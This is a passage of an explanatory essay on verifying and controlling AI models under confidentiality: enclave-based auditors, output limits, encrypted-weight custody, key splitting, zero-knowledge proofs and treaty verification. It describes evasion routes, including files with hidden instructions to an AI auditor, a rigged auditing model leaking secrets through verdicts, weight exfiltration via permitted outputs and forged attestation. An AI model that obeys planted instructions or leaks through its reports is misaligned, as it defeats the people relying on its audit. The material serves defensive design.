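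The same method could limit what an AI company looks for in its customers' conversations. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a system in which the company and the customer both sign a description of the monitoring, and both must sign again to change it. A company that had agreed to search for attempts to make weapons couldn't start searching for political opinions without the customer's consent. The search covers the text of the conversations, but the company's staff never have to read it.

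### A test with forty questions

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built and tested a similar auditor for computer code. The verifier can ask about 40 questions in a session, and a filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". The auditor can consult the company's files up to 50 times per question. At the start, the company signs a list with a hash of each file, and the audit stops if a file later fails to match. This prevents the company from changing the code during the audit, but it could still leave an embarrassing file off the list.

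Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code did what the paper described. The code was public, but Rowstron treated it as private for the test. Rowstron also gave the auditor the wrong code for some papers, and the auditor correctly distinguished the mismatched pairs from the genuine ones.

The prototype sent material to an outside company's AI model for analysis, because models small enough to run in the enclave weren't good enough. That may be acceptable for a university's code, but an AI developer is unlikely to send its training methods to a competitor's model. Rowstron expects enclaves on GPUs to solve this problem eventually, and the GLM-5.1 test suggests they already can for large open models.

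Rowstron doesn't try to stop a company from hiding instructions to the auditor in its files, and relies on a record of everything the auditor read to expose those instructions later. But the system encrypts the detailed record so that only the company can open it. A verifier who suspected cheating would probably need a court to make the company open it.

### How much could get out

GLM-5.1 shows how well an output limit protects weights. At eight bits per weight, its 744 billion weights come to about 6 × 10¹² bits, or 744 gigabytes. Someone who tried to smuggle them out through the permitted outputs would need at least this many runs:

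| Most that can leave in one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| A report of one megabyte | 744,000 |
| 80 bits, from 40 questions with four possible answers | about 74 billion |
| One bit | about 6 trillion |

At one bit a week, extracting all the weights would take about 114 billion years. Limiting each report to a megabyte gives less protection, because an automated system that produced one report a minute could release all the weights in about 17 months. An attacker who accepted a less precise copy, at four bits per weight, would need half that time. An operator that allows reports of this size also has to limit how many an evaluator can take out.

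Rowstron presents the 80-bit limit as protection for a 256-bit encryption key as well as for weights. After one session, an attacker would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possible keys to try, which is too many to search. But four sessions allow 320 bits, so an attacker who could get the auditor to answer questions about the key might learn all of it. To prevent this, the company has to count sessions as well as questions.

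If an auditor takes longer over some files than others, the time it takes to answer may also reveal which ones it had to read. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but the prototype doesn't do this.

All these limits restrict the volume of data that leaves the enclave. This works well for weights, because a few thousand bits of a 744-gigabyte model are useless, but it works poorly for secrets that are valuable even in small amounts. One megabyte of plain text holds about 170,000 words, more than enough to describe how a developer trained its model. A megabyte limit could keep almost every weight inside the enclave and still let out the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model.

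Some secrets take even fewer bits to reveal. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. If GLM-5.1 were closed, a rival could learn its size to the nearest billion weights from ten yes/no answers. A rival about to spend months choosing between two training methods could learn which one a leading developer had chosen from a single yes/no answer.

A rigged auditing model could leak that bit without breaking any rule. Someone could train it to report a violation whenever the company uses a certain method, whatever the official question was. The company would win its appeal, but by then the rival would know whether it uses the method. One defence is to have five models from auditors in different countries vote and to release only the majority's verdict, so that at least three of the models would have to be rigged.

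An output limit thus has to cover which questions an auditor may ask as well as how much information may leave, much as UIDAI's licences limit the kinds of detail an agency can check. Someone has to review the auditor's plan and decide which answers would be worth money to a competitor. The developer is best placed to judge that, but it also has a reason to call any embarrassing fact a trade secret.

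## Encrypted weights on machines the developer does not own

In the Gemini pilot, the weights stayed in Google's cloud. Some customers want to run a model on their own machines instead, often to keep medical records or government files within the building or the country. A developer could send such a customer encrypted weights and let a custodian, which could be the developer or a separate body, decide which machines get the key.

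Of all the AI arrangements, this one works most like an Aadhaar check. A machine sends signed evidence of the software it is running, and the custodian checks it against a list of approved software and answers yes or no. Unlike an Aadhaar "yes", which tells a bank very little, this "yes" comes with a decryption key. The key is typically 256 bits long, and for a model the size of GLM-5.1 it would unlock a file of six trillion bits. Counting the bits that leave the custodian doesn't protect the weights here, because the customer already has the encrypted file.

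### How a machine gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. (Pattern Labs is a security company that works with AI developers.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. An enclave starts on the customer's machine and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. It sends the custodian's key server an attestation report that includes the public key.
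3. The key server checks the chip's signature and compares the software with what it expects.
4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Nobody who intercepts it on the way can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The last step is the dangerous one because the weights have to be readable somewhere. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for large AI models. The design therefore tries to ensure that the weights are readable only inside the enclave.

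### AIGovTool, a model on loan

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a prototype of this kind called AIGovTool. Mithril sells enclave software, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In the example, a custodian has a valuable model, and a borrower wants to run it but can't be trusted with the weights.

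AIGovTool differs from the reference design in that the borrower's enclave starts empty, and the custodian sends the model itself over an encrypted connection once the attestation report passes verification. Until then, the borrower has no copy of the model to steal, even an encrypted one.

The custodian also sets a budget of queries. Suppose a hospital borrows a model that reads chest X-rays and gets 1,000 queries. Before each one, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the hospital has queries left. When the hospital runs out, the custodian can approve more or refuse. If the custodian shuts its server down, the enclave rejects every request, which Mithril Security calls a "non-removable off-switch".

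The custodian's records show how much the borrower uses the model, which is enough to send a bill or notice a sudden jump in use, but they wouldn't reveal what anyone asked. Because the enclave needs approval for every query, it presumably can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a broken network cable, and the hospital would lose its X-ray reader in either case.

AIGovTool never got beyond a proof of concept. The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model, on an Intel processor without a GPU. It was built on BlindAI, which Mithril no longer maintains. Mithril moved on to another product that supports GPUs.

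### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, another company that sells enclave software, published a more general scheme in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers were asking AI labs to run their best models on infrastructure the customers controlled, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within one country's borders. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, said that most products of this kind protect the customer's data, but this one "protects the model from the customer".

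The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, such as which software may run the model and what evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian both sign it. The custodian also runs a *key broker*, a server that stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise a customer could write a manifest with looser conditions, sign it with their own keys and present that instead. Siddique explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

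Siddique tried the public example with two requests. The broker released the key for the request that reported the approved software. It refused the one that reported a modified version, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

The customer's machine has to renew its permission to use the key at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The machine needs a clock its owner can't turn back, or the owner could keep the permission from expiring. Siddique also warns that when a program marks a key as deleted, that doesn't prove the key is gone from memory.

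The two schemes give the custodian different kinds of control:

| | AIGovTool | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|
| What the custodian sends | The model | The key to the encrypted weights |
| When it can refuse | Before every query | At first release and at each renewal |
| What it is in a position to log | Number of queries | Key requests, refusals and renewals |
| How it ends access | Refuses more queries or shuts down its server | Refuses to renew |
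| Stage of use | Proof of concept on abandoned software | Developer preview, September 2026 |

With AIGovTool, the custodian can cut off a borrower at the next query. Under the manifest, a customer whose machine renews once a day could keep using the model for up to a day after the custodian decides to end access, but a short network failure wouldn't interrupt the hospital's work. The custodian would also know less about how the model is used, since queries don't pass through the broker. A builder that doesn't run the broker itself would have to rely on the custodian to refuse access.

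OPAQUE says it has run the exchange of evidence and keys on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But Pogorelec found that the public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. A suite of 91 tests checks the protocol's logic, also against made-up certificates, and leaves out the GPU's cryptographic checks. Siddique says much the same about the tests and calls them a self-test, not an independent certification. The specification hasn't reached version 1.0, and neither Pogorelec nor Siddique names a customer using it with a valuable model.

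### What a model needs beyond a private chat

A service that protects users' questions already needs an enclave, attestation and encrypted connections. Protecting the model's weights requires further measures, partly because the weights have to be protected for longer. A question to a chatbot may need to be readable for only a few seconds, while the weights stay on a disk for months. Every customer who runs the model also has the same weights.

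The first concern is the code inside the enclave, since an approved program could still export the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so everyone can inspect it. The developer sends the model's architecture to the loader as encrypted data, along with the weights. Google's code for Gemini wasn't separated this way, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't read.

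If someone finds a flaw in an approved loader, the custodian has to remove that version from the approved list as well as approve a new one. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version, which would still pass the check, and use the flaw to reach the weights.

Once the weights are encrypted, access to them depends on who has the key. A good key server never gives its master key to anyone, so security then depends on who can edit the server's rules, including its list of approved machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to change the rules can in effect decrypt the model, because they can add a machine of their own. A custodian could have excellent cryptography and still let a single administrator change the list.

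The key server can be in any of three places. The cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use, but the company can access it and may be one of the parties the developer wanted protection from. A server the developer owns avoids this problem but is hard to build well and has to communicate over an outside network. The server can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, drew up security levels that Pattern Labs and Anthropic read as effectively requiring the third option for the most dangerous models.

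That requirement is hard to reconcile with having a custodian, because a custodian that never holds the key can't withhold it. It would need some other power over the enclave, such as AIGovTool's approval of each query.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want a log of every time the server decrypts weights, wherever the server is. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the server disconnected until someone needs to load the model. They also count the theft of encrypted weights as a real loss, because the thief can store the file and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. Customers who receive encrypted weights from a developer can do the same without stealing the file.

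None of this stops a customer from using the model's answers to train an imitation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes enclaves, concedes that extraction through a model's ordinary interface "cannot be fully prevented". A query budget slows such extraction.

### When the customer has the machine

The custodian approves a machine based on a signature, without seeing the machine itself. It assumes that only a genuine enclave could have produced the signature, but academic researchers undermined that assumption twice in the autumn of 2025.

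Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exposed data inside Intel enclaves and bypassed AMD's attestation. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on newer servers and extracted secret keys, including those that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. The researchers showed that this also undermined the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs. Both attacks required physical access to the machine. The equipment cost about $50 for the first and under $1,000 for the second. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

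That answer is fair for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre and mostly worries about hackers, but poor for a developer that sends weights to a customer it doesn't trust, because the customer has the machine in its own building and unlimited time with it.

Someone with a stolen attestation key could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. The broker's checks would pass, it would release the decryption key, and its log would list the computer as an approved machine. Pogorelec makes the same point about the manifest, that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The broker does check whether a signing key has been revoked, but a stolen key can't be revoked until someone discovers the theft.

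Some guidance overstates how well enclaves resist physical attack. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Nevo and colleagues, also at RAND, are more careful. For the models that need the most protection, they ask for enclaves with defences against physical attack, which Intel and AMD say they don't offer.

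A custodian could respond by releasing keys only to machines in data centres with guards and cameras, run by a company it trusts. This would probably help more than any change to the software, but the customer would no longer have the machine in their possession, as they had wanted.

### Why a stolen model is worse than a stolen database

A thief who has a model's weights no longer needs the operator to use the model. Copying Aadhaar's records still wouldn't let a thief issue answers that banks would accept, because UIDAI signs its replies. If the thief also took the signing key, UIDAI could issue a new one and tell agencies to reject the old one.

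Changing the key to a model's weights after a leak protects the next model but not the stolen one. The query budget, renewals and off-switch apply only to copies inside approved enclaves.

Signatures still matter to some users of a model. A hospital that must show its regulator that it uses an audited model will want signed evidence, which a thief can't supply. So a custodian would keep control only over customers who need such proof, and people who want a model for an attack don't need it.

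The damage from a stolen model also shrinks somewhat over time, because the model loses commercial value as better ones come out. But a model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so in five years.

Every additional customer adds to the risk, because a single leak is enough to expose the weights. If each site independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1% with one site, 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. When one Indian bank leaks its e-KYC files, the other banks' customers are unaffected, but one careless customer here would expose the weights however well the others had protected them.

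Openly published weights have no custodian. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors, writing about the safety of such models, observe that people can modify them however they like and use them without oversight, and that their spread is irreversible. A company that trains GLM-5.1 further on its own data could protect its version with a manifest, but anyone could still download the original GLM-5.1.

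### Splitting the key

A single custodian can be bribed, hacked or ordered to release a key. One remedy is to divide the key among several custodians so that none can release it alone. In Agrawal and colleagues' design for medical records, a regulator holds the keys and a hospital holds the data. This separates the key from the records but still leaves the whole key with one body.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among custodians in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. Each custodian gets one point on a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, say y = 42 + 5x. The first gets (1, 47), the second (2, 52) and the third (3, 57). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read off 42. One custodian alone can't find the key, because a line can run from a single point to any number on the axis. (Real systems use much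 larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.) A parabola can replace the line to require three custodians instead of two, since it takes three points to fix.

The benefit is easy to calculate if the custodians fail independently. Say each has a 5% chance of being dishonest:

| Arrangement | Chance that dishonest custodians can release the key | Chance that dishonest custodians can block a release |
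|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five makes a wrongful release almost impossible but lets any one of them cut off every customer. Three of five is a reasonable compromise. The figures are too optimistic if all five run the same software or answer to the same government, because they would then tend to fail together.

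The custodians also have to ensure that the key is reassembled only inside the enclave. If they send their shares to a central server that combines them, whoever runs that server again has sole control of the key. Each custodian should check the enclave's attestation itself and encrypt its share so that only the enclave can read it.

Even then, all five custodians rely on a signature from the same chip, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key would get approval from all five as easily as from one. Splitting the decryption key protects against a dishonest custodian, but not against the attacks of 2025, which would deceive honest custodians.

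It also does nothing about a copy that someone has already decrypted, which would still run if all five custodians destroyed their shares. The developer usually has a readable copy too, because it normally trains the model outside any enclave and encrypts the weights afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with this. The developer can destroy the readable weights as soon as the encrypted version exists, or train the model inside an enclave so that even the developer never has them. The first is much easier, but the custodians would have to trust that the developer hadn't kept a backup.

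## Verification between states that accept no common operator

People with a complaint about UIDAI can take it to court. India's Supreme Court reduced how long UIDAI can keep its logs, the state auditor examined its records, and Parliament changed the law it works under. Two rival states have no court, auditor or legislature above them both. Suppose the United States and China agree not to build AI models beyond a certain level of ability. Each wants to check the other's models, but neither will hand over its weights to the other or to a joint body that the other might infiltrate.

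Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, with nuclear warheads in place of weights.

### Inspecting a warhead without looking at it

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can tally by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to find out whether a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the owner can't let them learn how the warhead is built.

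One answer is a yes/no machine, in which a detector measures the radiation from the container and a computer compares it with a stored measurement, then turns on a green or red light. This is close to an Aadhaar check, with a sealed box in place of UIDAI. But the owner may fear that the box secretly keeps the measurement, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged the box to show green.

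Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed an inspection that never measures the secret, so there is nothing to hide. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and for each pair pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she did this. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been a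 one in ten chance that Bob left it uncounted.

In the 2014 design, neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a set of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a kind of shadow picture. The owner *preloads* each detector with the counts that a genuine warhead's picture would lack. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 (the other numbers here are invented):

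| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload, hidden from the inspector | 700 | 300 | 600 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 500 | 900 | 600 |
| **Final reading** | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Added by a fake with a part missing | 500 | 900 | 850 |
| **Final reading** | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,450 |

A genuine warhead of any design gives the same flat reading, which the detectors would also show if they had started empty with nothing in the beam.

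The owner could cheat by preparing preloads that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare several sets, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which item. One of the items is a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. If the owner has one fake and prepares a set of preloads to suit each item, there is an even chance that the inspector will match each set to the item it suits. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

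### What zero knowledge means

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could have produced the same transcript itself, knowing only that the claim is true.

An inspector who knows that a warhead is genuine also knows that every detector will read about 1,200. Without inspecting the warhead, she could write down random numbers scattered around 1,200, and nobody could tell them from the real results. She therefore can't learn anything about the design from the real results.

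The random variation in the total must not reveal the warhead's count either. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, which is about 35 for a count of 1,200. If the owner could set the preload to exactly 700, only the 500 counts from the warhead would vary, by about 22. Over many inspections, the inspector could work out the secret 500 from that smaller variation. The owner therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that both parts vary and the total varies as much as expected for a count of 1,200.

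Aadhaar's "yes" has nearly the same property when the bank already knows the claim is true. The bank that worked out a customer's age did so by asking about claims that might have been false, and it learned as much from each "no" as from each "yes".

The transcript of a zero-knowledge protocol convinces nobody but the inspector, who could have made it up. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, consider this poorly suited to arms control, where other countries may want proof that the two sides aren't colluding. By contrast, an agency can show UIDAI's signed replies to a court.

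### An experiment with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version at Princeton, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They represented the warhead with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood. The seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with, and the bubbles stay in place, so each tube records its total neutron exposure.

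Each exposure lasted about four minutes. The researchers tested every arrangement of cubes ten times and added the results, which gave an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They then calculated how likely readings at least as uneven as those observed would be if the object matched the reference.

| Object under the hood | Probability if it matched |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
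| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The test exposed the first three fakes beyond reasonable doubt. Whether it exposes the last, an aluminium cube, depends on the limit the two sides set. If the inspector rejects anything below 5%, the cube fails, but so does one genuine warhead in 20. With a limit of 1%, the cube passes. No court can settle an argument afterwards, so the states have to agree in advance on the limit and on how many times a failed item may be tested again.

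Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheater's odds in a larger inspection of ten items, in which the owner brings nine fakes, the genuine reference, and preloads to suit each. The inspector has a one in ten chance of giving the genuine warhead the preload made for it, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which they assume the test misses 10% of the time. Cheating therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. They think this may be low enough to deter a state, and repeating the test would lower it further.

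The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no plutonium. It shows that the principle works on simple objects, but it does not show that the method is ready for a treaty inspection.

### The reference warhead

The detectors show only that the items are alike. A panel convened by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out that the items could all match and still be no different from empty containers. To confirm that they are warheads, the inspector needs a reference warhead known to be real. Marleau and colleagues conclude that the protocol moves the problem of authenticating a warhead elsewhere.

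The best suggestion so far is for the inspector to choose the reference warhead from a missile on active duty, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies. Somebody then has to guard that warhead between inspections so that nobody can swap it. A later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, compared objects by a different physical effect, but it also needs a genuine reference.

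The protocol can also leak information about the warhead when something goes wrong. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a conference paper from the Sandia group, describes the extreme case, in which the neutron beam never comes on and the detectors show the preload itself, a negative of the warhead. A slightly misaligned warhead leaves faint edges in the readings. These may not be visible in a single reading but could emerge over many inspections, much as repeated Aadhaar checks reveal a customer's age.

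### A fingerprint for a model

Comparing two models is far easier than comparing two warheads. A state can publish a hash of its weights file, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the state has *committed* to that model and can't substitute another one later without detection.

The two states have to agree exactly how to calculate the hash. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a loosely specified method could let two models with different properties share a hash. This might happen if the method didn't specify the order of the weights, or took the hash too early in loading. A plain hash would also let a spy with a stolen file confirm that it was the real model. The state can prevent that by hashing the weights together with a secret random number.

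A fingerprint, like a row of matching containers, doesn't reveal the contents. A state could commit to a file of random numbers or to an old model it no longer uses. For the fingerprint to be useful, the state also has to prove something about what the model does.

### Proving what a model computed

Suppose China sends 1,000 test questions and the United States wants to prove that its committed model produced the answers it returns. It can attach a cryptographic proof, which works roughly like this:

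1. The prover runs the model and commits to all the intermediate numbers in the calculation, as well as to the weights.
2. It encodes these numbers as polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 7. If the calculation was correct, certain polynomials have to be equal.
3. The verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than ten points, so a point picked at random from an enormous range will almost certainly expose a false calculation.
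4. In practice a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far determines the points. The prover can't choose convenient ones, and the verifier doesn't have to be present.

The verifier checks far fewer numbers than running the model would involve, and it never needs the weights. If the prover also masks the numbers it reveals, the proof can be zero-knowledge.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) called such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI, but they now take much less computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one new system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The usual baseline is zkLLM, an older system, and the time given here for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

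| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would take one GPU about 26 hours and cost $64, a negligible expense for a state.

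Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for Sable. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, which is only 19 tests of 1,000 proofs each. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but by default each one checks a single token, the model's most likely continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

Sable's proofs also apply to a slightly altered version of the model. A proof requires every rounding step to be fixed, but ordinary AI software rounds numbers differently on different hardware, so Sable converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard text. On two newer models, conversion lowered scores in general knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points. A state would have to run the converted model,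 or its rival would have to accept a proof about a close approximation of the model in use.

Methods that need less computation check only samples. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one in which the prover commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the numbers along one path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds, but it sees the weights on that path, so every check reveals part of the model.

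Proofs about training are much further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion weights. The commitment takes more than two minutes per billion weights, and proving a challenge of 512 tokens then takes up to 130.6 seconds. Proving every token of a trillion-token training run at that speed would take about 8,000 years on one machine, so a verifier would have to rely on samples for training too.

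None of these proofs shows that a model is weak. If a model fails every question about bioweapons, the proof confirms that it gave those answers, but someone may have trained it to fail. The prover also has to see the questions, and a good question about bioweapons may contain dangerous knowledge. Harack (2026) proposes in *AI Verification* to deal with this in a neutral data centre that both states oversee. Each state would commit to its calculations as it ran them at home and later bring the data to the centre, where agreed programs would test it without showing either side the other's secrets. This comes close to the joint body that neither state wants, though both would guard the building and neither would have to trust its staff to keep a secret.

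### A chip as the third party

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trusted third party could inspect both sides and report only whether they complied, but that the great powers are unlikely to agree on one. It proposes building chips that do the third party's job instead.

Each AI chip would go into a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, which handles everything going in or out. It could count the arithmetic operations used in training and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than the agreed amount", without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key and could blow microscopic fuses that destroy the chip. The design would be public, so both sides could search it for faults.

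The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might block a very large training job unless several states had signed their approval. To keep the rules current, it could stop the chip from working unless the owner installed an update about every three months. Requiring several states' signatures to change the rules would prevent any state from changing them alone, but a state that depends on its rival's signature for updates may worry that the rival will withhold it in a crisis.

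These devices don't exist yet. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to show that the devices are feasible, after which industry would take over. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure and suggest starting with the enclaves that chip makers already sell.

As a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has drafted a treaty to restrict AI training, Gloria Z examined how much those enclaves could verify. Companies such as Apple and WhatsApp already use enclaves to convince customers that their data stays private. An inspector could use the same signed reports to confirm that a data centre runs only approved software, with safety filters and logging switched on. Commercial demand would pay for much of the work. But the companies designed these systems to stop a dishonest cloud operator, not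 a state that has the machines in its own building.

### The model nobody declared

Suppose all of this works, and China declares a model, commits to its weights, and proves that it scored below the agreed limit. The United States then has reliable information about that model only, and China could be running another that it hasn't declared.

Better cryptography won't reveal a model that the prover leaves out, because the proof starts from a commitment that the prover chose to make. Warhead inspection has the same gap, since it can authenticate every warhead presented without showing that no others are hidden. A hidden model is harder to find than a hidden warhead because it contains no radioactive material, and anyone with the file can copy it in minutes and keep it on a disk until it is needed.

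Enclaves can't rule out hidden computation either, because an enclave reports on the software inside it, and the owner can start another on the same machine without disclosing it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the owner secretly diverts 1% of that capacity, the hidden computation runs at 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it would reach the strict limit in the institute's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months.

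Inspectors could also look for missing capacity by comparing a data centre's electricity use and network traffic with the work it declares, or by demanding a calculation that a GPU can complete quickly enough only if it has the declared weights in memory. They could repeat randomly chosen jobs to check whether the owner had overstated how much computing power those jobs took. Gloria Z thinks a combination of these methods might work, but that there is no settled design yet, even for a known data centre.

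Petrie and colleagues propose chips that report on all their own work, which would help with the second enclave but not with chips that lack the device. To find secret data centres, they would monitor the factories that make AI chips and register every powerful chip in an international database. Even then, they expect to need inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and spies. A state that can make its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by going back to ordinary ones.

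### Could it make an agreement possible?

Supporters argue that these gaps matter less than they seem to. Harack holds that rivals restrain themselves only when they have credible information about each other, and that until now providing it meant exposing secrets. A state has less reason to refuse verification if it can show that its civilian data centres aren't doing military work and still keep secret what they are doing.

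In Petrie and colleagues' model, an agreement is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, both sides see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and neither values winning at more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power. A rough calculation gives the same break-even point. If the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, while keeping the agreement is worth 1.

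On these numbers, verification can miss some violations but must catch a serious one early. If a hidden project went unnoticed until its owner had a 90% chance of winning, cheating would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would fail. The four months in Gloria Z's example may therefore be short enough to matter. The result also depends on leaders believing the 10% figure, because a government that sees no real danger in the race has little reason to sign, however good the verification is.

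### Whose chips?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and anyone who holds the keys they put into their chips can forge an enclave's attestation report. If the United States uses these chips to prove something to China, China has to trust that no American agency has obtained a key. If China uses them for its own proofs, it has to worry that they contain a hidden way to leak its weights or switch off its data centres.

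In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to make Anthropic shut down two models in an evening. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what a similar letter might require a chip maker to do. If China used its own chips, American negotiators would have the same doubts about the Chinese government. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on chip makers based in one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty, and calls where the keys come from the hardest part to accept.

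Petrie and colleagues suggest that experts from both sides review the designs, then take sample components apart to check that they match. The inspector should choose the samples, just as the warhead inspector chooses the preloads. A random sample of 300 chips would very probably include an altered one even if only 1% of all the chips were altered. But taking chips apart can't detect a copied key, because the chip it came from is still as designed. One possible defence is to derive each chip's key from tiny random flaws in its silicon, so that the manufacturer never has to create or store the key.

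A state can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the maker of the chips that produced it. China could check an American proof with its own software on a Chinese computer, and a false proof would fail no matter which machine had produced it. For declared models, proofs are therefore the better basis for an agreement between rivals. Finding undeclared models still depends on counting chips, and each state would have to give the other access to its factories and data centres.
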